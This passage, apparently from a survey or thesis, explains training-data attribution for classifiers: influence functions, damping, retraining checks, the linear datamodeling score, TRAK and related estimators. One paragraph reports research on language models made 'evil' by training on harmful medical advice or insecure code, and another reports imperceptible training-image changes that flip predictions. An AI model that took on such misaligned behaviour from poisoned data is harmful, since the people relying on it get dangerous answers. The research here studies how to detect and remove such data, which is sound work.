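Koh and Liang's remedy is *damping*, which replaces H with H + λI and so adds λ to the curvature in every direction. With λ = 0.2, the curvature of −0.1 becomes 0.1 and the steps settle at 10. But the result now describes a bowl-shaped approximation of the loss near the trained parameters, not the loss itself. Damping also changes directions whose curvature was already positive. With λ = 0.01, a curvature of 0.001 multiplies the gradient by 91 instead of 1,000. Since few training examples constrain the parameters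 in such flat directions, damping may especially hide the influence of unusual examples.

If training stopped before reaching the minimum of R, the gradient of R is not zero, and further training would move the parameters even with the same data. Koh and Liang show that this adds roughly the same shift for every example, so the examples can still be compared. Newer estimators, which Zhu and Cangelosi (2025) review in *Revisiting Data Attribution for Influence Functions*, often replace H with an approximation that never has negative curvature.

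### Koh and Liang's comparison with retraining

Koh and Liang tested how much the broken assumptions matter by removing training examples one at a time, retraining, and comparing the actual change in test loss with the estimate. For the linear digit classifier, which meets the assumptions, the two matched closely for the 500 examples with the largest estimated influence.

The next test used a convolutional network, a standard type of image classifier, that had not converged after 500,000 training steps. With a damping of 0.01, the correlation between the estimated and real changes was 0.86 for the 100 most influential examples.

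That is a good result for a network that breaks both assumptions, but the test was easy in other ways. The network had only 2,616 parameters and was trained on a tenth of the usual images. After removing an example, Koh and Liang continued training from the existing parameters instead of starting again, which keeps the new network close to the old one. A correlation also doesn't show that the estimates are the right size, because they would correlate perfectly even if each were half the true effect.

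The formula's accuracy can also depend on the shape of the loss function. For a linear support vector machine, whose loss has a sharp corner, the formula greatly overestimated the effects. When Koh and Liang rounded off the corner for the influence calculation, the estimates had a correlation of 0.95 with the effects measured by retraining.

### A dog that helps to recognise a fish

Koh and Liang also used influence to compare how two image classifiers reach the same answer. Both classifiers learned to tell dogs from fish, using 900 training images of each. One was Inception v3, a large network, with only its top layer trained on this task. The other was a support vector machine that compares images by the distance between their pixels. Koh and Liang picked a photograph of a fish that both classified correctly.

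For the support vector machine, influence fell with pixel distance from the test image, and distant images had almost none. Fish close to the test image mostly helped and dogs mostly harmed. For Inception, influence was much less related to pixel distance, and both fish and dogs could help or harm. One of the most helpful training images was a dog. Koh and Liang conclude from the two most helpful images for each classifier that Inception had picked up the distinctive look of a clownfish, while the support vector machine matched images superficially.

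Highlighting parts of the test image could hardly have shown that a training image of a dog helped the model classify it. A dog image can help because the classifier learns a boundary between the classes, and examples from either class can improve that boundary. The claim about clownfish is less certain because it depends on a person looking at a few images and guessing what they have in common. The influence scores also cover only the 1,800 dog and fish images used to train the top layer. Inception had already learned its visual features from other photographs, so the images that taught it what a clownfish looks like probably have no influence scores.

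A different experiment gives stronger evidence of causation because Koh and Liang changed the training data and retrained the model. For each of 591 test images that Inception classified correctly, they used influence to look for an imperceptible change to one training image that would reverse the prediction. They succeeded for 335 (57%). Changing two training images reversed 77% of the predictions, and changing ten reversed all but one.

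### Influence functions on BERT

Han, Wallace and Tsvetkov (2020), in *Explaining Black Box Predictions and Unveiling Data Artifacts through Influence Functions*, tested whether the estimates are useful for BERT, which is much larger than Koh and Liang's convolutional network. They trained one classifier on 10,000 film-review sentences from SST-2 and another on 10,000 inference pairs from MultiNLI, with "neutral" and "contradiction" merged into a single label, non-entailment. The film-review classifier was right 89.6% of the time and the inference classifier 84.6%.

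They used small training sets and froze the first eight of BERT's twelve layers so that less of the network was trained. Even so, scoring all 10,000 examples for one test input took about ten minutes on a graphics card. They set the damping to 0.003 so that the repeated step would converge in a reasonable time. This choice is understandable, but it means that limits on computing time partly determined which examples count as influential.

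For each test input, Han and colleagues removed a tenth of the training examples, retrained the classifier and measured its confidence in the original prediction. They repeated this with five random starts. The table gives the average change in confidence.

| Examples removed | Sentiment | Inference |
|---|---|---|
| The 10% that most support the prediction | −6.0% | −11.6% |
| The 10% that most oppose it | +0.2% | +2.0% |
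| The 10% with influence closest to zero | −1.3% | +1.0% |
| A random 10% | −1.7% | +0.1% |

The first row is clear evidence that the formula can find supporting examples. The evidence about opposing examples is weaker, since the 2.0% rise for inference had an uncertainty of 1.4%. Removing examples with no estimated influence changed confidence about as much as removing random ones, though slightly more for inference.

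The experiment tests large groups of examples, not individual ones. If the 1,000 most supportive sentences contributed equally to the 6.0% fall, each would account for 0.006%, far less than the random variation between training runs. The ranking can therefore be useful even if the estimate for a particular sentence is mostly noise.

### Do influential words and influential examples agree?

Han and colleagues next compared influence with gradient saliency, using the gradient-times-input score for each word. If "superb" led the classifier to call a review positive, then positive training reviews containing "superb" should be influential. In sentiment analysis, as expected, training examples with the same label as the prediction were more influential if they contained the test input's most salient word than if they contained less salient words. In natural language inference, the trend was reversed.

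They also deleted a word from the test input, recalculated every influence score and counted how many of the ten most influential examples were still in the top ten.

| Deleted word | Sentiment | Inference |
|---|---|---|
| Supports the prediction most | 65.2% | 46.0% |
| Has a middling score | 84.2% | 79.3% |
| Counts most against the prediction | 75.6% | 33.0% |

On the sentiment task, deleting the most supportive word changed the list most, as expected. On the inference task, deleting the word that counted most against the prediction replaced two thirds of the list, although this should only make the classifier more confident in the same answer.

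Han and colleagues infer that saliency suits tasks where single words decide the label and that influential examples may be more useful for natural language inference. The disagreement between the two methods doesn't alone establish which is wrong, and it may not be a real conflict. A training pair can have the same relation between premise and hypothesis as the test pair without sharing any of its words. Checking whether the two pairs share a word wouldn't reveal this similarity.

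### Measuring reliance on word overlap

One such relation is the share of the hypothesis's words that also occur in the premise. Han and colleagues used HANS, a diagnostic dataset in which this share is always 100% but only half the pairs are entailments. A classifier that treats overlap as a sign of entailment will get most of the non-entailments wrong.

In one pair, the premise is a passive sentence meaning that the secretary encouraged the manager, and the hypothesis is its active form. The classifier correctly predicted entailment. The training pairs that most influenced this prediction had nothing to do with managers or secretaries. One paired "Inverse price caps" with "Inward caps on price". But the premise and hypothesis in these pairs shared many words, whether the pairs supported or opposed the prediction. This suggests that the classifier may have relied on word overlap instead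 of the grammar of the passive.

To turn this impression into a number, Han and colleagues fit a curve to the 10,000 training pairs, separately for each test input:

overlap = a + b·influence + c·influence²

Influence is measured in standard deviations from the average, and c is the coefficient of the squared term. If pairs at both extremes of influence have more overlap than the rest, the curve is U-shaped and c is positive. If overlap is irrelevant, c should be near zero. The average c was about 0.0033 for the HANS pairs and 0.00065 for 50 ordinary pairs from MultiNLI. For a training pair whose influence is ten standard deviations from the average, the squared term therefore adds 0.33 to the fitted overlap, on a scale from 0 to 1, in HANS and 0.065 in the ordinary data.

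They then added "not" to the hypotheses of the HANS entailments, which made the hypotheses false. The average coefficient for overlap fell from 0.00305 to 0.00053, while a similar coefficient for the presence of a negation word rose from −0.00113 to 0.00027. Han and colleagues interpret this as two clues competing, with overlap as evidence for entailment and negation as evidence against it.

That fits the numbers, but another of their results makes me doubt how much the coefficient measures reliance. It was almost the same for HANS pairs that the classifier labelled entailment (0.00328) and non-entailment (0.00330). Han and colleagues conclude that the classifier still recognised the overlap when it chose non-entailment. If so, the coefficient shows that the classifier represents overlap, not whether overlap decided the label. The coefficient could also be high just because pairs with a lot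 of overlap have similar gradients.

Han and colleagues say that finding a pattern in the most influential examples is necessary but not sufficient for concluding that the classifier exploited it. I am not sure it is necessary. If thousands of training examples show the same pattern, removing one of them makes little difference, especially if the classifier fits that example well and its gradient is therefore small. The classifier might then depend heavily on a pattern that does not appear in the most influential examples.

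### Which part of the example mattered?

Suppose the most influential example for the label paralegal is the biography of another paralegal. It may have mattered because of the word "Restitution", the pronoun "She", the style of the opening sentence or a combination of these, and the user has to guess which. Han and colleagues' coefficient is one way to check, but Pezeshkpour, Singh and colleagues (2021) object in *Combining Feature and Instance Attribution to Detect Artifacts* that it can test only a pattern someone has already thought of.

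Koh and Liang's formula already allows a more general answer, because a training example can be changed instead of removed. If z′ is the biography with "He" in place of "She", then

change in parameters ≈ −(1/n) H⁻¹ [∇L(z′, θ̂) − ∇L(z, θ̂)]

This formula estimates the effect of replacing a single word in the training data, again without retraining. Koh and Liang point out that it suits text, where changes come in whole words, but they did not try it on text. For features with continuous values, one can take the derivative of the influence with respect to each feature.

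Koh and Liang applied influence functions to a classifier that predicts whether patients will return to hospital. They deliberately removed twenty children under ten who had not returned from the training data, leaving only four, three of whom had returned. The classifier then misjudged many children in the test set. For one of these children, the four training children were each 30 to 40 times as influential as the next most influential patient, and the feature marking a patient as a child contributed much of that influence. Inspecting the classifier's weights would not have revealed this, since 14 of the 127 features had larger weights than the child feature.

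Pezeshkpour and colleagues apply the same idea to text. They take the gradient of a training example's influence with respect to its words and highlight the highest-scoring words. They call this *training-feature attribution*. To find patterns, they collect the top word from each highly influential example and list the most frequent ones. Alternatively, they train a simple classifier to distinguish the most influential examples from the least influential using their words, and report the words with the largest weights.

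The first test used IMDB film reviews that contain a numerical rating, such as "8/10". Deleting the rating changed BERT's label for 9% of the test reviews, and inverting it (from 8 to 2, say) changed it for 34%. So the classifier used the ratings, and as with "She" and "He", replacing the rating had a larger effect than deleting it. The table shows how often a number from 1 to 10 was among each method's five highest-ranked words.

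| Where the method looks, and how | Ratings found |
|---|---|
| The test review: gradient | 64% |
| The test review: integrated gradients | 78% |
| Influential training reviews: gradient | 98% |
| Influential training reviews: word classifier | 48% |
| Similar training reviews: gradient | 84% |
| Similar training reviews: word classifier | 99% |

The methods in the last two rows pick the training reviews whose representations are closest to that of the test review, without using an influence function. Similarity also did better than influence at finding word overlap in HANS. A method can evidently help people find a pattern in the data without estimating what would happen if an example were missing, so success at this task is weak evidence that the influence scores are right.

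For that reason, Pezeshkpour and colleagues end their procedure by changing the inputs and checking whether the predictions change. In a dataset of abusive tweets, training-feature attribution picked out tokens such as "white", "is", "!" and "@". Masking "white" changed the label of 33.3% of the tweets that contained it, and masking "!" changed 7.6%, compared with 1.8% for a random token. This confirms that the classifier responds to these tokens, although "white" may be relevant to whether a tweet is abusive.

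A small user study supports the complaint about bare examples. The researchers planted false clues in the training reviews, such as particular first names in positive ones. Nine graduate students who work with such models then tried to identify the clues from explanations of the classifier's mistakes. They succeeded 3.7% of the time with influential training reviews alone, 31.6% with highlights on the test review and 47.0% with highlights on the influential training reviews. Most of those who saw only the influential reviews gave up early. The exact figures are unreliable with so few participants, but 3.7% is a very poor result for people with this experience.

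Highlights on training data can also reveal that a network relies on a feature missing from the test input. Bacha and George trained an image network to tell sheep from cows and put a red square in the corner of every training image of a sheep. The network often mistook sheep without the square for cows. For one such mistake, a standard saliency map highlighted the sheep, since the test image had no square, but the influence map of the most influential training image highlighted the square. Adding a red square to the test image would also have exposed the problem, but only someone who already suspected it would have tried that.

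Bacha and George also checked whether their maps identify pixels that matter for learning. They kept 20% of a training image, replaced the rest with the average colour and trained the network on the altered image for one more step. Keeping the highest-scoring pixels lowered the loss on the test image by 0.078, while keeping random pixels raised it by 0.083. The difference was no longer clear when they kept 70% of the pixels. One extra step is a much weaker intervention than training without the image. Their scores also compare gradients without using the Hessian.

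### From concepts to training data

A user may want an explanation in terms of a concept rather than words or pixels. If gender influenced the paralegal label, for example, the user may want to know which biographies led the classifier to use gender, whatever words those biographies used for it. Several recent methods attribute concepts to training data, but they have been studied on models that generate text or images rather than on classifiers.

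Park, Lai and colleagues (2025), in *Concept-TRAK*, give the example of a generated pencil drawing of Pikachu, the Pokémon character. The character's owner would want to know which training images the model learned to draw Pikachu from, but ordinary attribution mostly returns other pencil drawings. Park and colleagues therefore compare the model's outputs for the prompts "pencil drawing of Pikachu" and "pencil drawing", and trace the difference to the training images. The second prompt is in effect a foil that shares the style but not the character.

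Kowal, Paulo and colleagues (2026), in *Concept Influence*, use a concept vector instead. If a(x) is the activation of a layer and v is the direction for the concept, they replace the gradient of the test loss with the gradient of v · a(x):

concept influence = ∇(v · a(x_test))ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z)

They tested this on language models that had learned bad behaviour from examples such as harmful medical advice or insecure code. Half of each training set was harmless. They scored the examples, removed those with the highest scores, retrained the models and had another language model rate how "evil" their answers were. Removing examples by concept influence reduced the rating more reliably than removing them by ordinary influence.

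A much simpler method was sometimes just as good. It multiplies v by the activation of each training example, which measures how strongly the example expresses the concept without estimating the effect of training on it. Scoring 1,000 examples this way took 57 seconds, compared with 1,170 for concept influence. On a set of real conversations, the simpler method gave the best results of any method. But it sometimes failed completely when the harmful examples were wrong solutions to maths problems, which presumably don't look evil even if training on them makes the model evil.

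In a classifier of biographies, concept influence would find the training examples that strengthened the activation for gender. These examples don't by themselves explain the label, because the last layer may not use that activation. Errors in the vector v also affect the score, so if v points partly towards "paralegal", the method will select some examples because of their profession.

The formula can also be used in a way that avoids this problem. If v is the row of W for paralegal minus the row for attorney, then v · h is how far the fact's score exceeds the foil's. The influential examples would then be those that made the network favour paralegal over attorney, not counting any effect they had on W.

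Chen, Luo and Pan (2026), in *Mechanistic Data Attribution*, trace the origin of a different kind of internal feature, the *induction head*. An induction head is a part of a language model that continues repeated sequences, so that after "A B … A" it makes "B" more likely. They scored the training texts by their influence on these heads and retrained small models with up to 10% of the texts removed or duplicated. Removing the most influential texts delayed the heads or temporarily weakened them, and duplicating those texts made the heads appear sooner. Removing or duplicating random texts had no noticeable effect. Many of the influential texts were repetitive, such as computer code and tables.

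But the heads eventually reached about the same strength whichever texts were missing. Chen and colleagues conclude that the heads result from the training data as a whole, and that particular texts mainly affect how quickly the heads form. A classifier may well learn to use gender in biographies in a similar way. Nearly every biography expresses gender, so the classifier could learn to use it from almost any large sample, and no short list of training examples would explain why it did.

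## Checking training-example explanations by retraining

Influence functions only estimate the leave-one-out effect of a training example. Retraining the classifier without that example measures the effect directly. If the probability of "paralegal" falls from 0.90 to 0.88, the measured effect is 0.02.

### Why a single comparison is weak evidence

A second run on the *same* data might also have given 0.88, because training starts from random weights and takes the examples in random order. Suppose the probability varies between runs with a standard deviation of 0.05, while the example's true effect is 0.002. The difference between two runs then has a standard deviation of 0.05 × √2, or about 0.07, which is 35 times the effect. An estimate from one comparison would have the wrong sign almost half the time.

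The usual remedy is to average over many runs. If f(D, ξ) is the output on the test text after training on the dataset D with random choices ξ, the *expected leave-one-out effect* of an example z is

effect(z) = E[f(D, ξ)] − E[f(D without z, ξ)]

With k runs on each dataset, the noise shrinks to 0.05 × √(2/k). Reducing it to half the size of the effect would take 5,000 runs with the example and 5,000 without it.

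In *Distributional Training Data Attribution*, Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues (2025) trained a small network to predict the strength of concrete, retrained it with single examples deleted, and compared the measured changes with predicted ones. The correlation was close to zero for individual runs but approached 90% when they averaged over hundreds of runs. They conclude that leave-one-out retraining works but is noisy. The result shows that a signal can exist under the noise, but not how strong it is in a text classifier, because their network is tiny by current standards and predicts a number instead of choosing a class.

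Averaging takes fewer runs if the two runs in each pair start from the same weights and see the examples in the same order, because much of the noise then affects both and cancels in the difference. In the example above, a correlation of 0.9 between paired runs would reduce the number of pairs needed from 5,000 to 500. Sharing these random choices also comes closer to meeting Woodward's requirement that an intervention leave the other causes unchanged.

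In *LoRIF*, Li, Le and colleagues (2026) ran such a test on GPT2-small, a language model with 124 million parameters. They picked 50 of 1,024 training texts at random. For each of 50 random seeds, they trained one model on all 1,024 texts and 50 models that each lacked one of the chosen texts, for a total of 2,550 runs. Removing a text shrank its batch from eight texts to seven and left the other batches unchanged.

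They then ranked the 50 deletions for each of 487 test texts, once by measured effect and once by estimated influence. The average correlation between the two rankings was 0.40 for LoRIF, their own estimator, and 0.36 for LoGRA, an older one. Some of the disagreement may come from noise that remained after 50 seeds, so the estimates could be more accurate than these correlations imply. Measuring all 1,024 deletions would have taken 51,250 training runs. The same design would take 500,050 runs for a classifier with 10,000 training examples.

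### One classifier or the procedure that made it

Averaging over many retraining runs reduces the noise, but it gives an example's expected effect under the training procedure, and the user asked about one classifier from one run. Suppose 90 of 100 runs with a certain biography produce a classifier that chooses paralegal, and 85 of 100 runs without it do. The biography raises the chance of that label by five percentage points, but the user can't tell from this whether their own classifier would have chosen differently without it.

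The owner of the classifier could repeat the original run exactly, with the same seed but without the biography. This would show whether removing the biography changes the label in that run, but the result may be fragile. Deleting the biography slightly changes every later update, and small differences in the weights can grow during training. If deleting an unrelated biography of a surgeon also flips the label, the flip is only weak evidence that the content of either biography mattered. A useful control would be to delete randomly chosen examples instead and retrain with the same seed.

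An average also hides changes in how much the runs vary. Mlodozeniec and colleagues give an example in which removing one data point shifts the average prediction most, while removing its neighbour barely moves the average but makes the predictions far more uncertain. They also ranked random groups of training images for handwritten-digit classifiers, once by effect on the average output and once by effect on the output's variance. Only 11% of the groups in the top tenth of one ranking were also in the top tenth of the other. A list of average effects would therefore miss an example that matters because it makes the label reliable across runs.

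### Duplicates and group removal

Suppose the training set contains two nearly identical biographies of the paralegal who worked on victims' claims. Removing one and retraining leaves the probability at 0.90, because the network learns the same thing from the other, but removing both lowers it to 0.60. Each biography therefore has a leave-one-out effect of zero, although together they account for 0.30. Repeating the retraining wouldn't help, since zero is the correct effect of each single deletion. Masking had the same problem with "superb" and "delightful".

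Researchers now mostly remove groups of examples, partly because examples in real datasets share a lot of evidence even though few are exact duplicates. A group also has a larger effect than one example, so fewer retraining runs are enough to detect it. Han and colleagues' test on BERT, for example, removed a tenth of the training set at a time.

For each of ten test texts, Li and colleagues deleted the blocks with the highest or lowest LoRIF scores from a corpus of 232,585 text blocks, retrained GPT2-small three times and measured the change in perplexity (how badly the model predicts the test text).

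| Blocks removed | Highest scores | Lowest scores |
|---|---|---|
| 128 | +0.87 | −0.07 |
| 1% | +2.87 | −0.68 |
| 10% | +7.87 | −2.65 |
| 25% | +13.11 | −4.25 |

Deleting supposedly helpful blocks made the prediction worse and deleting supposedly harmful ones improved it, even though both deletions shortened training by the same amount. The effect was strongest at the top of the ranking. Deleting the first 128 blocks, 0.06% of the corpus, raised perplexity by about 0.007 per block, compared with 0.001 per block for the top 1%. But deleting blocks as a group doesn't show that each one mattered, since 40 of the 128 blocks, for example, could have caused the whole increase.

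### The linear datamodeling score

The standard measure of accuracy also uses groups. Researchers draw many random subsets of the training data, often 100 subsets that each contain half of it, and train several models on each. An attribution method predicts the output for a subset S by adding up the scores of the examples in it. The *linear datamodeling score* (LDS) is the rank correlation between the predicted and the actual outputs:

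LDS = rank correlation, over subsets S, of Σ_{z in S} score(z) and E[f(S, ξ)]

For example, suppose a method gives four training examples A, B, C and D the scores 3, 1, 0 and −2.

| Subset | Sum of scores | Average probability after training |
|---|---|---|
| A and B | 4 | 0.90 |
| A and C | 3 | 0.92 |
| B and D | −1 | 0.50 |
| C and D | −2 | 0.40 |

The method swaps the top two subsets and ranks the others correctly, so its LDS is 0.8. A perfect ranking would score 1, and random rankings would average about 0.

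The LDS depends only on ranks, so multiplying all of a method's scores by ten doesn't change it. Mlodozeniec and colleagues note that common approximations of the Hessian often rank the effects well but get their scale badly wrong. A high LDS therefore doesn't justify a statement such as "this biography raised the probability by 0.02".

The LDS also changes which effect counts as correct. In random halves of the training set that contain a given copy of the duplicated biography, the probability of paralegal is 0.90. About half of the subsets without that copy still contain the other, so their average is 0.75. A method therefore does better on the LDS if it gives each copy a score of 0.15, although deleting either copy from the full dataset doesn't change the probability. A score of 0.15 is arguably a better explanation than zero because it directs readers to the two biographies. But each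 copy would also have scored 0.15 if the network had needed both to reach 0.90, so these scores, like Shapley values, don't distinguish the two cases.

### Learning the effects from many training runs

*Datamodels* (Ilyas and colleagues, 2022) estimate the effects straight from retraining. After training models on many random subsets, one fits a linear formula that predicts the output from which examples were present:

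f(S) ≈ b + Σ w_i · (1 if example i is in S, otherwise 0)

Each weight w_i is the estimated effect of one example. This is LIME's procedure with training examples in place of words, and a full training run in place of each pass through the classifier. The formula is fitted to the same kind of data that the LDS uses for testing, so with enough runs it should score as well as any additive method can. But with 10,000 examples, fitting the weights takes at least 10,000 training runs unless most of the weights are close to zero.

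### Compressing the gradients

*TRAK* (2023) needs far fewer models. It keeps the structure of the influence formula but multiplies each example's gradient by a random matrix, which shortens the gradient from millions of numbers to perhaps a few thousand. This random projection roughly preserves the dot products between gradients. The Hessian for the shortened gradients is small enough to invert, and averaging the results over several trained models reduces the noise. LoGRA and LoRIF project the gradients of each layer separately, and LoRIF compresses them again for storage.

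Li and colleagues compared several estimators on GPT2-small. The times are for scoring 487 test texts, after the initial processing of the training data.

| Estimator | LDS | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Similarity of representations | 0.01 | 0.15 seconds |
| Dot product of compressed gradients, no Hessian | 0.06 | 3.5 minutes |
| LoGRA | 0.31 | 3.5 minutes |
| LoRIF | 0.34 | 4.8 minutes |
| EK-FAC influence, uncompressed gradients | 0.39 | 20 hours |

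EK-FAC approximates the Hessian layer by layer with products of smaller matrices. Adding a Hessian to the dot product raised the LDS from 0.06 to 0.31, so most of the score here comes from correcting for the rest of the training data.

Similarity of representations scored almost zero, although it was often good at finding shared clues in Pezeshkpour and colleagues' experiments with BERT.

### Differentiating through training

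The influence formula uses only the final weights. *Unrolled differentiation* instead follows an example's effect through every update. Let r_t be the rate at which the weights at step t would change if the example had slightly less weight in training. If η is the learning rate, H_t the Hessian at that step and g_t the gradient of the example's loss, then, leaving out the batch size,

r_{t+1} = (I − ηH_t) r_t + ηg_t

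The last term applies only when the example is in the current batch. For a single weight with η = 0.1, H = 1 and g = 2, one visit to the example sets r to 0.2. If the example doesn't appear again, r shrinks to 0.18, 0.162 and so on, as updates on the other examples move the weight back. If it appears at every step, r settles at g/H = 2, the value from the influence formula.

Mlodozeniec and colleagues prove a general version of this. Under certain conditions, the unrolled derivative approaches the influence formula late in training, except in directions where the loss is flat. The loss doesn't have to be convex, which may explain why influence functions work for networks that violate their original assumptions. In the concrete task, the two sets of predictions reached a correlation of about 90%.

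Following every training update takes a lot of computation. SOURCE (2024) divides training into a few segments and treats the curvature and gradients within each as constant. In *MAGIC* (2025), Ilyas and Engstrom differentiate through a training run whose random choices are fixed, and describe the resulting accuracy as near-optimal. Fixing the choices suits a user who asks about one particular classifier. However, the derivative gives the effect of slightly reducing an example's weight, so predicting the effect of deleting the example is still an extrapolation. *Under the Influence* (Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues, 2026) adds that such methods don't scale well to many test inputs.

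### A different question from retraining

Bae, Ng and colleagues (2022), in *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?*, looked for the reasons why influence functions match retraining well for logistic regression but often poorly for neural networks. They split the mismatch into five parts:

1. Retraining from random weights can end at a different solution from retraining that continues from the trained weights. The formula is closer to the latter.
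2. Damping, which makes the Hessian invertible, also acts as a penalty on moving away from the trained weights.
3. If training stopped early, retraining partly shows the effect of training for longer.
4. The formula replaces a curved response with a straight line.
5. The program solves for H⁻¹ times a vector only approximately.

Across tasks that included image classification and language modelling, the first three parts accounted for most of the mismatch. For most networks, the last two were at least ten times smaller. Bae and colleagues conclude that influence functions compute a fairly accurate answer to a question other than leave-one-out retraining. They call the quantity the *proximal Bregman response function*. It describes the weights θ that minimise

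(1/n) Σ D_i(θ) + (λ/2)‖θ − θ̂‖² − (1/n) L(z, θ)

D_i(θ) measures how far the new prediction for training example i is from the trained network's prediction. The second term penalises distance from the trained weights θ̂, and the last rewards a higher loss on z. Together, the terms describe how the network would change if it had to get worse at z while keeping its other predictions and staying close to its current weights.

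For understanding one trained classifier, this question has the advantage of starting from that classifier rather than from a new random network. It also helps explain the good results of Koh and Liang, who continued training from the existing weights after each deletion.

The proximal Bregman response function can understate how much a training example affected what the network learned. Suppose a biography led the network to use a gender cue, which then changed its predictions for many other biographies. Retraining without that biography could undo all of those changes. The proximal Bregman response function is designed to preserve the changed predictions, so much of the cue would remain. Whether its result counts as an explanation therefore depends on whether the user wants to know how the network came to use the cue or how much the current prediction still depends on the example.

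Mlodozeniec and colleagues instead attribute the poor match with retraining to noise. Both explanations could be true, but if noise is the whole problem, the correlation should keep rising with more runs, whereas it should level off below 1 if the formula estimates something other than the effect of retraining. The rise to about 90% on the concrete task supports the noise explanation, although that test used unrolled differentiation and a small network.

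### Better curvature estimates

*Better Training Data Attribution via Better Inverse Hessian-Vector Products* (Wang, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) improves the calculation of H⁻¹ times a vector. Koh and Liang's iterative method for this can take thousands of rounds. Stopping it early, after J rounds with step size α, has roughly the same effect as adding damping of 1/(αJ), which mainly reduces the contribution of the flat directions. For example, if α is 0.1 and J is 100, the extra damping is 0.1.

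Their method, ASTRA, starts from the EK-FAC approximation and uses it to rescale every step, so that flat directions converge about as fast as steep ones. It usually converged in fewer than 200 rounds. When the researchers discarded the flat directions in networks for classifying digits and clothing, the LDS fell considerably, so these directions evidently contain much of the information about which examples mattered.

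ASTRA's influence estimates reached an LDS of around 0.5 in many settings, and averaging them over several trained models often raised it to 0.6. The largest gain over EK-FAC was for ResNet-9, a convolutional image classifier, where the averaged estimates scored 0.6, compared with 0.25 for EK-FAC. ASTRA also outscored TRAK in most settings. The tests covered image classifiers, two regression tasks and GPT-2, but no text classifiers. For GPT-2, the researchers fine-tuned 1,000 models to obtain the reference outputs.

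These gains seem to contradict Bae and colleagues' finding that solver error is a minor part of the mismatch. One possible reason is that EK-FAC makes extra simplifying assumptions for convolutional layers, so its errors there can be unusually large. The measures also differ, since Bae and colleagues compared the sizes of the gaps, while the LDS averages the outputs over random seeds and then compares only ranks. Averaging may remove much of the difference between solutions that start from different weights, so solver error would make up a larger share of the remaining error.

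A simpler correction addresses examples that supply most of the curvature in their own direction. In Bacha and George's regression, a weight of 0.91 came entirely from one point, but the influence formula estimated that point's effect as only 0.0826. *Rescaled Influence Functions* (Rubinstein and Hopkins, 2025) divides each estimate by one minus the example's *leverage*, its share of the curvature. The leverage here is 1/1.1, or 0.909, so the corrected estimate is 0.0826 / (1 − 0.909), or 0.91, which matches the true effect.

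The correction is exact for deleting one point from a linear regression like this, but adding the rescaled estimates for duplicates still underestimates the effect of deleting them together. With two copies of the point, the model learns a weight of 0.952. Deleting one copy lowers the weight by 0.043, as the rescaled formula predicts. Deleting both lowers it by 0.952, but the two rescaled estimates add up to only 0.087.

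### The smallest set that flips the label

A user who wants to contest a decision might find it more useful to know the smallest set of training examples without which the classifier would have chosen the other label than to have a score for every example. This is a contrastive explanation, in which the chosen label is the fact and the other label is the foil. It also allows for evidence that several examples share, because it considers the examples together.

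Retraining once for every set of examples that could be deleted is impractical, since 10,000 examples have almost 50 million pairs alone. A shortcut is to estimate each example's effect on the difference between the two logits and first delete the examples that most increase the predicted label's lead. If the logit for paralegal is 1.2 higher than the logit for attorney and the largest estimated effects are 0.5, 0.4, 0.2 and 0.2, deleting the first three examples would leave a lead of 0.1, and deleting all four should flip the label. Retraining without those four examples tests the prediction. For a neural network, the test needs several runs with different random seeds, including some on the full data to measure how often the label flips when no examples are deleted.

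In *How Many and Which Training Points Would Need to be Removed to Flip this Prediction?*, Yang, Jain and Wallace (2023) used influence functions to look for training examples whose removal would flip a prediction. For simple text classifiers with a convex loss, they often found fairly small sets that did so. Retraining these classifiers gives a definite answer because a convex loss has a single best solution, whereas retraining a fine-tuned BERT would not.

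If retraining without the set flips the decision, the set is large enough, but a smaller one may exist. Additive scores can easily miss the smaller set, because two duplicates can each have a tiny score and rank low even when removing both would flip the decision. If the smallest set contains four biographies, a person can read them and object that one has the wrong label, but if it contains 2,000, the decision rests on a broad pattern in the data, and naming any one biography as the reason would be misleading.

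### Do influential examples contain the relevant evidence?

Sindlinger and colleagues tested whether influence functions find the training text from which a language model learned something specific. They trained GPT-2-type models on up to 5.6 billion tokens and proceeded as follows:

1. They divided the training text into sentences with a certain property, such as a reflexive pronoun, and sentences without it.
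2. They trained one model on everything and another only on the sentences without the property.
3. They looked for test pairs such as "The boy hurt himself" and "The boy hurt herself" for which only the full model preferred the correct version.
4. They checked whether the sentences with the highest influence had the property.

The study covered four grammatical phenomena and also facts, such as Warsaw being the capital of Poland. One of its rankings scores each training sentence by its influence on the correct version of a test sentence minus its influence on the incorrect version, which serves as a foil. Influence from words the two versions share should therefore largely cancel.

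On average, the influential sentences were relevant, but they didn't always have the property. The number of relevant sentences, and the way they were relevant, varied with the phenomenon, the size of the model and the method. Retraining without the sentences that have the property is a strong check of whether they mattered as a group. But each amount of training data had one seed, so chance could still decide the results for individual test pairs.

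An explanation that lists a sentence without the property as influential isn't necessarily wrong either. Sindlinger and colleagues cite work by Misra and Mahowald, who removed phrases like "a beautiful five days" from a training corpus and found that models still learned the construction from related ones. A biography classifier could similarly learn to rely on "Ms." partly from biographies that contain only "she". A reader who checked whether the influential examples contain "Ms." would wrongly dismiss those biographies.

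The opposite error is to trust examples because they look relevant. Li and colleagues had a language model rate the top training example that each method found for OLMo-3-7B. Retraining a model with seven billion parameters many times would have taken too much compute, so they trained OLMo-3-7B for one more step on the retrieved examples and measured how much the probability of the test output rose.

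| Method | Relevance (1 to 5) | Rise in probability (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Similarity of representations | 2.83 | 0.14 |
| LoGRA | 2.49 | 0.55 |
| LoRIF | 3.04 | 0.99 |

The examples retrieved by similarity looked more relevant than LoGRA's but had about a quarter of the effect. Training for one more step on an example shows how it would change the finished model, which can differ from how it changed the model during the original run. This still tests the example's effect by intervening on the model, unlike a reader's judgment that two texts are related.

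## Comparing words and concepts on the same classifier

Studies of words, concepts and training examples tend to report effects on different scales, such as a fall in probability, accuracy or loss. Comparing the three requires applying the same measure to the same classifier. The 2021 experiments by Jacovi and colleagues come closest. They apply the same measure to words and concepts in two classifiers, one for biographies and one for inference pairs.

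### The fact's share of two probabilities

Their measure looks at only two classes, the fact and one foil. If p stands for the probabilities before an intervention and q for those after it, then

effect = p(fact) / [p(fact) + p(foil)] − q(fact) / [q(fact) + q(foil)]

Suppose a classifier gives paralegal a probability of 0.6 and attorney 0.3, and masking "She" changes both to 0.4. The share of their combined probability that goes to paralegal, the fact, falls from 0.6/0.9, or 0.67, to 0.4/0.8, or 0.5. The effect is about 0.17, and it is positive because the pronoun shifted the classifier towards paralegal over attorney.

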